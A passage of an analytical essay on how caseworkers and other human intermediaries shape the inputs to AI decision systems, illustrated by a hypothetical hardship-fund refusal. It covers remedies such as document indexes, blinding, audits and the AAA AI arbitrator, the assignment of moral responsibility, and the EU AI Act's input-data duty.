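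Loss of privacy is a serious drawback. A year of Lind's bank statements could reveal her medicines, her trade union and her religion, although the fund only needs to know where one deposit came from. Distraction is probably a smaller drawback, at least for short files, judging by Kumar and colleagues' tests.

A compromise is to send the caseworker's page with an index of all the documents in the file, and let the system open the ones it needs. The system could then find the letter from Lind's sister and check what she wrote about the €900 without reading a year of purchases. But the index has to be specific, because an entry like "correspondence, 1 page" gives the system little reason to open the letter.

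### Evidence from opposing sides

Courts often rely on each side to supply what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed when this works even for a receiver who takes the evidence at face value. They assumed that the parties know the facts and can withhold evidence but not forge it. They also assumed that whenever the receiver is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party prefers the decision that the full facts support. That party then has a reason to produce the missing evidence.

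The city could assign one officer to argue for Lind and another to protect the fund's money. The fund's officer would send the bank statement with the €900 deposit, and Lind's officer would respond with the sister's letter. If the sister had since told Lind to keep the money and the fund's officer could prove it, that officer would send the proof too. The AI system would not have to work out whether either officer had left something out, which is useful because language models often fail to account for how evidence was selected.

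Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered how to get people to look for evidence. They assumed that an employer can't observe how hard an investigator searches and can base pay only on the resulting decision. In their model, evidence for one side changes the decision unless evidence for the other side cancels it out.

Suppose a search costs the investigator €10 of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. A single investigator earns a bonus if the decision changes in either direction. The chance of earning it is 30% after searching one side and 42% after searching both (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search adds 12 percentage points, because its result may cancel the first. The bonus has to be about €83 to make the second search worthwhile (€10 / 0.12), which costs the employer €35 per case on average.

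With two advocates, each earns a bonus if their own side prevails. If both search, each has a 21% chance of earning it (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of about €48 is enough to motivate each advocate, and the average cost falls to €20 per case. Using two advocates is therefore cheaper here than paying one person to be thorough, although the €20 covers only the bonuses, not the cost of employing a second officer.

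The argument fails if one side has far fewer resources. Suppose each side has a decisive document to find in every case. A company's lawyers find theirs 90% of the time, while a tenant without a lawyer finds theirs 30% of the time. If these chances are independent, the file contains only the company's document in 63 of every 100 cases and only the tenant's in 3. An AI system that treats every file as complete will favour the company in most of these disputes.

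Hearing from both sides also fails when both want to hide the same fact. A builder and a homeowner who disagree about the price of an extension might both keep quiet about a cash payment meant to avoid tax if a tribunal that knew about it would refuse to enforce the contract.

Most benefit claims have no opposing party who could correct the file. Adding one would make applying for help adversarial, and the system could still reach a one-sided verdict when given both sides' evidence, as the models in Xu's experiment often did.

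### Confirmation by the people concerned

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, available since November 2025, combines opposing parties with a check on how the system reads their submissions. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the following steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. They submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities.
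2. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct its summaries.
3. It then writes summaries of the whole case, including the main issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on these, and their comments go to a human arbitrator.
4. The system analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
5. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary and issues. The parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft.

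Suppose a roofing company claims $40,000 from a warehouse owner. The company writes in its position statement that the owner delayed the work by 40 days, but the system's summary lists 14. The company will probably notice the mistake and correct it before it affects the award.

Now suppose the company doesn't submit an email in which its own supervisor admits that the crew laid part of the roof in the rain. The system accurately summarises everything it received, so the company can honestly confirm the summary. The human arbitrator can read every document the parties submitted, but not the email. The owner could raise the point only if they knew about the email or had other evidence of the rain.

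When the service began, AAA-ICDR described the parties as "the first level of human oversight". The parties do oversee how the system reads their documents, but each has already chosen which documents it will read. The right to comment also gives each party another chance to frame the facts.

A related service, the Resolution Simulator, could make selection easier. It produces a non-binding decision from one party's submission, using the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm Dechert suggests parties use it for a trial run. The roofing company could compare the simulated decisions with and without the email, much as the loan officers tried different figures. The simulator would not show how the owner might respond.

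There is very little evidence from real disputes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association doesn't appear to have published results from completed cases since then. It claims that the system makes cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing.

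Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association claims a larger time saving, with cases taking 30–45 days instead of 60–75. None of these figures measure how often parties correct a summary or whether the awards are right.

The same kind of check could do more for Lind, because somebody else chose what to include. If the city showed her the caseworker's page before the system received it, she could point out that her sister's letter was missing. She would have less reason to report an omission that helped her. She might also approve a page that left out the loan if she didn't know the loan mattered. The city could reduce that risk by printing the fund's rules in plain language next to the page.

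### Hiding details that could bias the decision

Some remedies give the system less information. They are meant to remove framing and irrelevant details that could bias a decision, such as an applicant's race or which party in a dispute is the user.

Removing such details works better than telling a model to ignore them. Christian and Mazor tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They ran each decision with every combination of two genders and four races, and once with neither gender nor race given. The table shows the average distance, in logits, between the models' answers and the answers they gave without this information.

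| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' overall bias for or against particular groups. But they moved the answers further from what the models would have decided without the information, and often made a "yes" more likely.

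Christian and Mazor then tried *self-blinding*, in which a model sends a version of the case without the biasing details to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer. The researchers prepared these versions themselves. Both models adopted the copy's answer in the great majority of cases, and no significant bias for or against any race or gender remained.

The models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. In 78% of Qwen's requests to the copy, a pronoun such as "she" still revealed the person's gender.

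Self-blinding only partly worked in disputes between a user and someone else. The researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" before consulting the copy. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A deployer could avoid this bias by removing the labels with ordinary software and using the copy's verdict directly. Removing a detail from the input should work on any model if nothing else in the text reveals it.

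This method requires at least one more run per case and may hide something relevant. Removing the word "sister" from Lind's file might prevent a bias about families who lend each other money, but it would also hide that the letter's author may want to help her.

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem with human experts. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had judged to be a match years before. The examiners heard that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Three now decided that the same prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgment. The sample was tiny and the suggestion unusually strong.

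William Thompson, an American scholar of law and psychology, proposed in 2011 that laboratories use *case managers*. A case manager reads the police file, talks to the investigators and decides what the examiner needs to know. The examiner might learn that a fingerprint came from a curved bottle, which can distort the print, but not that the suspect has confessed.

Case managers are also mediators. They can withhold something the examiner needs or reveal the expected answer in how they word a request. But they don't compare the prints, so their knowledge of the confession can't directly affect the comparison. The laboratory can also give them a written rule and check whether they followed it. A small laboratory may find the extra post hard to afford.

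Another method, *sequential unmasking*, has the examiner record a judgment before receiving further information. An AI system can do this easily. The hardship fund could have the system estimate a probability from a file with names, family relationships and the caseworker's opinions removed, save the result, and then run the full file. If the two results fall on opposite sides of 0.60, an officer could check whether the added details deserved that much weight.

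### Logs, re-runs and repeated entries

The city could keep an input log to track omissions, such as a missing letter, that blinding does not address. The log would list every document in the source record, whether the caseworker sent it, and the reason if they didn't. The law sometimes already requires parts of such a log.

A log written entirely by the caseworker can have the same gaps as the page. It is safer for the mailroom or upload system to add each document when it arrives. The caseworker can still leave out the sister's letter, but the log will show that they did. If the AI system also receives the list, it can request the letter. A warning about gaps in the record also helped the judges Shah and colleagues tested.

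A re-run audit measures how much the caseworkers' choices affect the system's answers. For each application in a random sample, the city runs the system twice on the caseworker's page and once on the full file. The repeat run on the page is needed because a model can give different answers to the same text.

Suppose that, in a sample of 200 applications, using the full file changes the decision in 24 cases (12%) and running the page a second time changes it in 8 (4%). The caseworkers' selection and wording then account for roughly 8 percentage points. The margin of error is about 5 points either way if the two counts are treated as independent.

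A sample that is large enough for the whole office can still be too small to assess one caseworker. If a caseworker's pages change the decision in 12% of cases and the audit includes ten of their files, it has a 28% chance of finding no changes (0.88¹⁰). The city could include more cases near the threshold, where a small change in the input is most likely to change the decision, but then it could not use the raw results to estimate the rate for all applications.

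The decision on the full file isn't always right, because the system may overlook something in a long record. A person therefore has to read at least the files where the decisions differ. The city could also call a few applicants and ask whether the file left anything out, since a re-run can't reveal a fact that nobody recorded.

Counting repeated entries takes much less work. The software can save every version of a page with its result and alert a reviewer when a caseworker changed a figure or phrase just before an application passed. The European bank's risk-management system stored this kind of information about the bank's loan officers. A second entry may only correct a typing error, so the reviewer needs the documents as well as the count.

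The city can also run each page several times and average the results, so that caseworkers gain little from resubmitting an unchanged page. Caseworkers can still try different wording, and one who knows about the log could test it in an ordinary chatbot before entering anything in the official system.

### The hardship file with every remedy in place

Suppose the city uses all of these remedies for Lind's application. It asks standard questions, lets her check the page, indexes the documents, removes biasing details and audits a sample. The table shows what each remedy might catch.

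| Fault | What could catch it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker leaves out the sister's letter | The document index, or Lind's check of the page | Lind's sister explained the loan by telephone and nobody made a note |
| The page mentions only "financial help from family" | A question about the amount and repayment | The model assumes an answer instead of asking |
| The page says that Lind "claims" the money is a loan | A run with neutral wording | The neutral version also removes a doubt that was justified |
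| The page calls the €900 wages | A comparison with the payslips and bank statement | The money came from a second employer whose payslips are not in the file, so the false entry looks plausible |
| Lind doesn't mention that she has to repay the money | A standard question about repayment | She misunderstands the question or is embarrassed about the debt |
| Lind and her sister invent the loan | Evidence from an opposing officer | Neither sister admits it, and no document contradicts them |

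The row about wages needs care, because a payment from a second employer would be wages. If the €900 was a loan, as in Lind's case, the bank statement should at least show who sent it. An officer could catch the false entry by asking why the sender's name isn't on any payslip.

The remedies may help less in combination than their separate results suggest. Suppose the page leaves out a loan in 100 applications, and a standard question reveals 60 of those loans. If having applicants check the page also reveals 60% of the loans, and the two remedies fail independently, only 16 loans remain hidden. But both remedies depend on applicants understanding that a loan matters. If the 40 people who misunderstood the question also overlook the omission on the page, all 40 loans remain hidden.

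A document index doesn't depend on what the applicant understands, so it would probably reveal more of those 40 loans than another question would. But it can only reveal loans that were documented, and many loans between relatives aren't. The city also has to keep the checks in proportion to a €600 grant. If they cost €60 per application, checking ten applications costs as much as one grant.

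## Moral responsibility for the decision

Suppose the city wrongly refuses Rosa Lind's application, so she still has no money for her rent. Her caseworker's page left out her sister's letter, the AI system counted the borrowed €900 as income, and an officer signed the refusal. The caseworker can truthfully say that the system decided, the officer that nothing on the page looked wrong, and the developer that the model never received the letter.

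### Cause, blame and repair

Calling people responsible for the refusal can mean that they caused it, that they are to blame for it, or that they have to answer for it by explaining it and putting it right. If the upload software loses a letter the caseworker attached, the caseworker's page helps cause the refusal, but the caseworker is not to blame. The city still owes Lind an explanation and €600 because it refused her.

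In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out the usual test for blame. People are morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Blame varies with the degree of ignorance or compulsion.

Thompson also distinguishes one causal factor among many from the cause that people single out. Which cause they single out depends partly on what they expected of each person. For example, an oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but still count as one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty.

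Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If the caseworker hid the letter and an officer who knew about it did nothing, both could be fully to blame. The €600 is a fixed sum, so if several parties have to pay it, they must divide it.

### The argument that the mediator is responsible

The case against the caseworker has three premises:

1. Whoever controls what a decider sees partly controls the decision.
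2. The mediator could foresee the effect on the decision.
3. Nobody later in the process could and should have corrected it.

The conclusion is that the mediator is responsible for the decision.

Blaming the mediator also requires showing that they should have acted differently. A caseworker who sends an accurate and complete page about an ineligible applicant controls what the system receives and can foresee the refusal, but has done nothing wrong. Lind's caseworker should have sent the letter, because the fund's test depends on income and the letter shows that the €900 wasn't income.

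The third premise only affects whether the caseworker is *solely* responsible. If an officer should have caught the omission, the officer is also to blame, but the caseworker isn't necessarily less to blame.

### "The system would have refused her anyway"

The city could test this by running the file again with the letter. If the system still refuses, the caseworker's omission did not cause the refusal. A caseworker who hid the letter on purpose would still be to blame for trying.

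The excuse is more troublesome when there are two mistakes. Suppose a colleague had also wrongly recorded Lind's rent arrears as paid, and either mistake alone was enough for a refusal. Both people could truthfully say that the city would have refused her anyway. Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone, and nobody is responsible. He therefore uses a modified test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other sufficient cause. Without the colleague's mistake, Lind would have been paid if the letter had been included, so leaving it out was a cause of the refusal. The colleague's mistake was a cause for the same reason.

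A model's answers can vary randomly, which makes it harder to tell whether leaving out the letter caused Lind's refusal. Suppose the model refuses 90 of every 100 applicants like Lind without the letter and 20 with it. If leaving out the letter never helps anybody, the omission accounts for 70 of the 90 refusals, or 78%. Nobody can tell whether Lind is one of the other 20, who would have been refused even with the letter. That uncertainty could matter if the caseworker had to pay compensation, but it makes little difference to blame, because the caseworker took the same risk with all 100.

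### "Nobody could have predicted it"

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this objection its best-known form. He argues that people can be responsible only for what they control, and that a manufacturer normally passes control of a machine to its operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

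Machines that learn during use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias says there is a *responsibility gap* when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

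Lind's caseworker can't easily use this argument. Thompson holds that officials can be responsible for a specific mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The caseworker could have predicted that the model might count borrowed money as income, even though they could not have predicted that it would return 0.55 instead of 0.62.

Rotterdam's caseworkers have a much better excuse, because their manual did not mention that their notes were used by the fraud algorithm. They helped cause some of the scores, but the blame belongs to the people who designed and approved that use of the notes.

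Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning during use. A language model usually stays the same between updates, so the city can test how it treats unexplained deposits and tell its caseworkers the results. Testing can't cover every possible page, but it leaves the city with less of an excuse.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that if responsibility can be traced to a human, others can hold that human responsible, and if it can't, and machines aren't fitting targets either, the demand for somebody to blame is misplaced. This seems right about blame, but Lind would still want an explanation and her money.

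Danaher also describes Christian List's proposal to hold some AI systems responsible much as people hold organisations responsible. The comparison works poorly for the hardship fund's model, which has no money to pay Lind and no power to change how the office works.

Another response is for people to accept the responsibility voluntarily, as *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes for medicine. This works better for making amends than for assigning blame, because the city can promise to put right every wrong refusal, but a caseworker who did nothing wrong doesn't become guilty by volunteering to take responsibility.

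Lind's refusal would fall into a true gap only if the caseworker sent a complete page, the city tested the system properly, the officer checked the file with care, and the system still refused her for a reason none of them could have anticipated. This could happen, but most failures of mediation involve somebody who left out a fact or designed a form without room for it. Even in a true gap, somebody can pay for the loss. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and notes that society bears the cost of such accidents.

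### "A reviewer signed off"

An officer's signature matters only if the officer could have found the mistake. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues distinguish three arrangements in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025). In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the system's answer through or stop it. In an *endpoint action*, the system does its part, then the person makes a final choice that affects the result. In an *involved interaction*, the person and the system pass the work back and forth.

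An officer who receives only the caseworker's page and a score, and can only approve or block the refusal, is doing trivial monitoring and has no way to discover the sister's letter. An officer with an index of the documents, enough time and the authority to reopen the case could find the letter, and would share the blame if they didn't look. But if the caseworker hid the letter, even a careful officer's signature is a weak defence for the caseworker, because the officer relied on the caseworker's page.

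Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. Their theory started from the debate about autonomous weapons but is meant to apply more widely. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. An image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Lind's refusal fails a similar test. Whether the €900 was a gift, wages or a loan, the caseworker's page would have looked the same and the system would have given the same answer. The model may respond perfectly to the page, so the city has to apply this test to the caseworker, the form and the model together.

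The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person may have acted long before the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who allows caseworkers four minutes per file may be responsible for omissions they could not avoid.

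Users also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should check this before takeoff, though the pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of the check. Likewise, a caseworker who notices that a form has nowhere to record debts should report it before anyone is wrongly refused.

### One refusal, six origins

In all six versions, Lind qualifies, but the system's input doesn't show that the €900 was a loan, and an officer who has only the caseworker's page signs the refusal. In the first five, the page gives one total for the money Lind received in May, so nothing looks missing. In the sixth, the page includes the note "see letter about the €900", but no letter is attached.

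| Why the loan is missing | Caseworker | City (deployer) | Developer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the mailroom misfiled the letter, and a reasonable search did not find it | Not to blame | To blame if it knew that letters were going astray | Not to blame | Reasonable answer |
| Haste: a quota left too little time to read the file | Partly to blame | Mainly to blame | Not to blame | Reasonable answer |
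| Unexamined prejudice: the caseworker trusts relatives' letters less when the applicant is from Lind's ethnic group | Mainly to blame | Partly to blame if it ignored the pattern | Not to blame | Reasonable answer |
| Deliberate omission: the caseworker wants her refused | Mainly to blame | Partly to blame if it ignored warnings | Not to blame | Reasonable answer |
| The form has no field for debts or comments | Not to blame, unless they noticed and kept quiet | Mainly to blame if it designed or approved the form | Partly to blame if it supplied the form for this purpose | Reasonable answer |
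| The AI should have noticed the missing letter | To blame if careless | Partly to blame if it never tested for missing attachments | Partly to blame if it sold the system as able to check files | Faulty answer |

The city has to explain the mistake and pay Lind in every version. She needs the money just as much whether the caseworker was careless or malicious.

Responsibility is hardest to divide in the version with the quota. Officials often say they had no choice, but Thompson replies that they usually mean they did not choose the options. A caseworker with four minutes may have had to skip something, but could perhaps have skipped the grocery purchases instead of the letters, or marked the page "file not fully read". The city also knew more than any caseworker about the likely results. Suppose the quota makes caseworkers miss a decisive document in 4 of every 100 files. A city that handles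 5,000 applications a year can then expect about 200 such mistakes, even though no caseworker expects to miss Lind's letter.

The caseworker with the unexamined prejudice may sincerely believe they judge every letter on its merits. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Someone who decides whether people can pay their rent should check their own habits, particularly if the office has shown them that they forward such letters less often for one group. Until someone points this out, the caseworker is less to blame than a colleague who knowingly discriminates.

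In the sixth version, the system gives a faulty answer but receives no blame in the table. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, report a broad consensus among philosophers that such systems are not appropriate targets of moral blame, although List's proposal is an exception. The fault is still evidence about the people behind the system. The city would probably have discovered the problem if it had tested ten pages with missing attachments.

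### Many hands

The version with the inadequate form could involve a dozen people, including a consultant who drafted the form, a committee that shortened it, a manager who approved it and several caseworkers who complained about it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and chose.

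In his later work, Thompson recommends describing the outcome as precisely as possible. For example, "The form still had no field for debts three months after caseworkers complained" points to whoever received the complaints and could have changed the form, while "Lind couldn't pay her rent" points to nobody in particular.

He also criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to blame individuals. One of its chairs said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Leniency could be defended in a similar way in a benefit office, where caseworkers who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. But a report that blames only "the process" gives the next manager little reason to behave differently.

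Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more damage than its members' individual faults can account for. He proposes putting named people in charge of finding and correcting flaws in the organisation's design, so that others know whom to blame if they fail. These people need to know the organisation well and also be independent of it, which is difficult because much of the best information comes from friends on the inside. For the hardship fund, such a person could oversee the form and the quota, and read the complaints about both.

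### Mediators who take the blame and mediators who escape it

The people blamed when an automated system fails are not always the ones who deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. These operators, whom she calls *moral crumple zones*, had limited control over the system but take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

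One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, so they had to infer it, wrongly, from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks. Early news coverage still focused on human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but they were acting on bad information, as an AI system does when it receives a misleading page.

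A caseworker can easily end up in the same position. Their name is on the page, but the quota and the shortened form may not appear in Lind's file. In the versions with the quota and the form, an investigator who reads only the file would therefore blame the caseworker too much.

The AI system can also protect a mediator from blame. The caseworker who hid the letter can tell Lind that "the computer refused you", and she may never ask what the computer received. Montgomery (2026) argues in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that institutions similarly blame either the system or the person who approved its answer, whichever suits them. An investigator can guard against both by finding out what the caseworker knew and could have changed. The city needs some of the records already described to make this possible.

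Kneer and Christen tested how people assign blame when an AI system is involved. They had 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI system for others. All participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

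Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average they still rated the AI's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human, though less responsible than the human pilot. The average for the general and pilot together was about the same in both cases.

If these results carry over to benefit offices, a caseworker who used to make decisions personally would get less blame after handing them to an AI, while one who used to brief a human colleague would get more after briefing an AI instead. But Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people, so replacing a human colleague with an AI may not always increase the caseworker's blame.

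The general did not choose what the pilot knew, so he is an imperfect stand-in for a mediator. A closer test would describe to everyone the same wrong refusal, made after a caseworker left out the letter, and vary whether the caseworker had sent the page to a person or an AI. If people do blame the caseworker less when an AI decides, that could encourage omissions, since participants in the die-roll experiments cheated more when a machine did the reporting.

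### False context and selective context

Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss what Claude should do when it can't verify what people say, for example when a user who claims to be a doctor asks about maximum doses. They write that if someone gives false context to get help, some or all of the responsibility for any resulting harm "shifts to them". They think Claude has acted reasonably if it did its best on a sensible reading of the information it had, even if that information turns out to be false.

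This fits a caseworker who falsely reports the €900 as wages when nothing on the page contradicts it. The system's refusal is reasonable and the caseworker is to blame. But the passage is meant to help Claude decide which requests to assist with. Its only support for the claim about responsibility is that most people would agree, and Anthropic, as a developer, has an interest in users taking responsibility. The passage also doesn't settle who should repair the harm to someone like Lind, who told no lies.

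The word "shifts" may also mislead, because it suggests that the user can take on blame only by relieving Claude of it. A user who lies is to blame for lying, and Claude's answer is reasonable if Claude had no good reason to doubt the lie. If Claude overlooked an obvious contradiction, its answer would be faulty, but the user would be no less to blame.

The passage mentions only false context. Elsewhere, Askell and colleagues forbid Claude to create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar methods. They apply this rule only to Claude's own statements, but if selective emphasis can be deceptive when Claude uses it, it can also be deceptive when a caseworker does. A caseworker who leaves out the letter in order to make the system mistake the loan for income should bear about as much responsibility as one who labels it "wages".

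Most selection is not deceptive, since every summary leaves something out. If Lind typed her own application and didn't realise that the loan mattered, she deceived nobody, and there is little reason to hold her responsible for the refusal.

The system should also do more when it receives selective context. "Deposit of €900" leaves open where the money came from, which "wages of €900" would appear to settle. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose, as before, that 30 of every 100 unexplained deposits are loans, and that those applicants would otherwise qualify. If 1,000 caseworkers sent such a page, refusing every application would wrong 300 people. The system should therefore ask about the deposit, and if it doesn't, some of the blame belongs to the developer or the city. There would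 have been much less reason to ask if the caseworker had included the €900 in a monthly total without listing it separately.

The constitution also states that Claude need not be the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy it have their own safeguards. A city whose officers see only the caseworker's page can't rely on that reasoning, because it has no other safeguard against a missing letter.

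### The Cheyenne candidate

In 2024, a library worker named Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, make his decisions. Wolfson (2024) reports in *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* that Miller said he would feed VIC all relevant data on each issue, including residents' emails and hundreds of pages of supporting documents, and let it do "100% of the voting". He claimed that he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident.

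Legally, Miller was the candidate. Laramie County stated in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that no AI was running for office there and that only qualified voters could be candidates. Thier reports in *The rise and fall of America’s AI mayoral candidate* (2024) that OpenAI cut off VIC in June for breaking its rules on political campaigning, but that Miller built a second version on the same service. He received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and came fourth.

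Had he won, Miller would have been the mediator, the deployer and the person with the legal power to decide. His claim about influence was wrong even if he meant to be scrupulously fair, because he would have judged which data were relevant and had already told VIC to be sceptical of lofty proposals. An example from the sitting mayor, Patrick Collins, shows how much such judgments can matter. The city was installing emergency call boxes at a downtown car park because people thought it was unsafe at night, although the data did not show a danger. A mediator who considered only crime figures relevant would have left out the reason for the call boxes.

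Miller offered to point a camera at his laptop to prove that he followed VIC's answers. The camera could have shown him copying an answer faithfully, but it could not have shown a letter that he never opened.

If Miller had given VIC a property developer's traffic study but left out the neighbours' objections, the first two premises would clearly have applied to him, because he would have controlled what VIC saw and could have foreseen which way the omission would push its vote. He could also have corrected the vote, since he would have held the office. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to answer for the outcome and can't blame the coin. Miller would similarly have had to answer for every vote, even when the documents he supplied were fair.

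His best defence would be that he had announced the arrangement and the voters had accepted it. That might answer a complaint that he had delegated his decisions, but it would not excuse giving VIC a selective file, because he had promised to supply all the relevant data. If he forwarded all the city's official papers, the staff who prepared them would bear much of the responsibility for what was missing. He would still be responsible for choosing VIC and for its instructions.

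One of those instructions was never to change its votes. If the neighbours' objections turned up a day later, VIC could not reconsider, and Miller would have to break his promise or let a mistaken vote stand. Both options would be bad, but he would have created the dilemma himself.

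## Legal responsibility for the inputs

Rosa Lind's simplest legal remedy is probably an ordinary appeal. She would submit her sister's letter, and the only question would be whether she meets the fund's test. But an appeal doesn't help people who never find out that information was missing, and it may come too late to prevent an eviction. People in these situations need a rule about what goes into the AI system. The closest one is Article 26(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

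### The duty to supply relevant data

Article 26(4) of the AI Act requires deployers of *high-risk* AI systems, to the extent that they control the input data, to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's updated text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

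High-risk systems include those used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. One is access to essential services, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. This area includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so the hardship fund's model is very probably high-risk. The duty doesn't apply to Lind if she asks a chatbot about her rent at home, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

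The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires directly and uses to produce its output. The sister's letter never reached the system, so it isn't input data. The duty applies to the caseworker's page, so compliance depends on whether that page is good enough without the letter.

The page would easily meet a relevance requirement, since Lind's hours, her arrears and the €900 deposit all bear on whether she can pay her bill. Such a requirement can keep out irrelevant material, such as the remarks on make-up that reached Rotterdam's algorithm, but it doesn't add missing information.

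"Sufficiently representative" is harder to apply. In statistics, a sample is representative if it resembles the population it came from, but one applicant's page isn't a sample of applicants. The phrase could mean that the page must give a fair picture of the applicant's circumstances, so that leaving out the letter breaches the duty. It could also mean only that the city's applicants must resemble the people for whom the developer built the system, in which case one missing letter hardly matters.

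The Act's rule on training data supports the city. Article 10(3) requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete". Article 26(4) omits the last requirement, so the city could argue that lawmakers chose not to require complete inputs. Lind could reply that the system is meant to find out whether somebody can pay a bill, and that a page which makes a debt look like income defeats that purpose. Her reading fits the rule's aim better, but the city's is closer to the text.

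*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the requirement seems to call for a single assessment when the deployer starts using the system, although the wording leaves some room for requiring later assessments too. If a single assessment is enough, the city would have to check its form and its guidance for caseworkers once, but would not have to check the page about Lind.

### Control over caseworkers and applicants

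The duty falls on the city as the deployer, not on the caseworker personally. The city controls the page in the ordinary sense, because it sets the page limit and employs the person who writes the page. A quota that regularly kept letters out of the input would be a strong example of a breach.

If a caseworker disobeyed clear instructions and hid the letter, the city might argue that it had lost control of the data. Accepting that argument would weaken the duty in cases where a mediator is dishonest. A court would probably ask what the city had done to prevent or detect such omissions.

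If Lind types her own application, the city controls the questions but not what she remembers or chooses to disclose. A form that asks for "all money received this month" without mentioning repayment encourages the mistake, and the words "to the extent" suggest that the city is responsible for the questions. If the form asks about repayment and Lind answers "no" because she is embarrassed, the city has a good defence.

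A developer can make the duty more precise in its instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to include specifications for the input data "when appropriate", and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions for the fund's model called for any letter that explains a deposit, submitting a page without the letter would breach them, whatever "representative" means.

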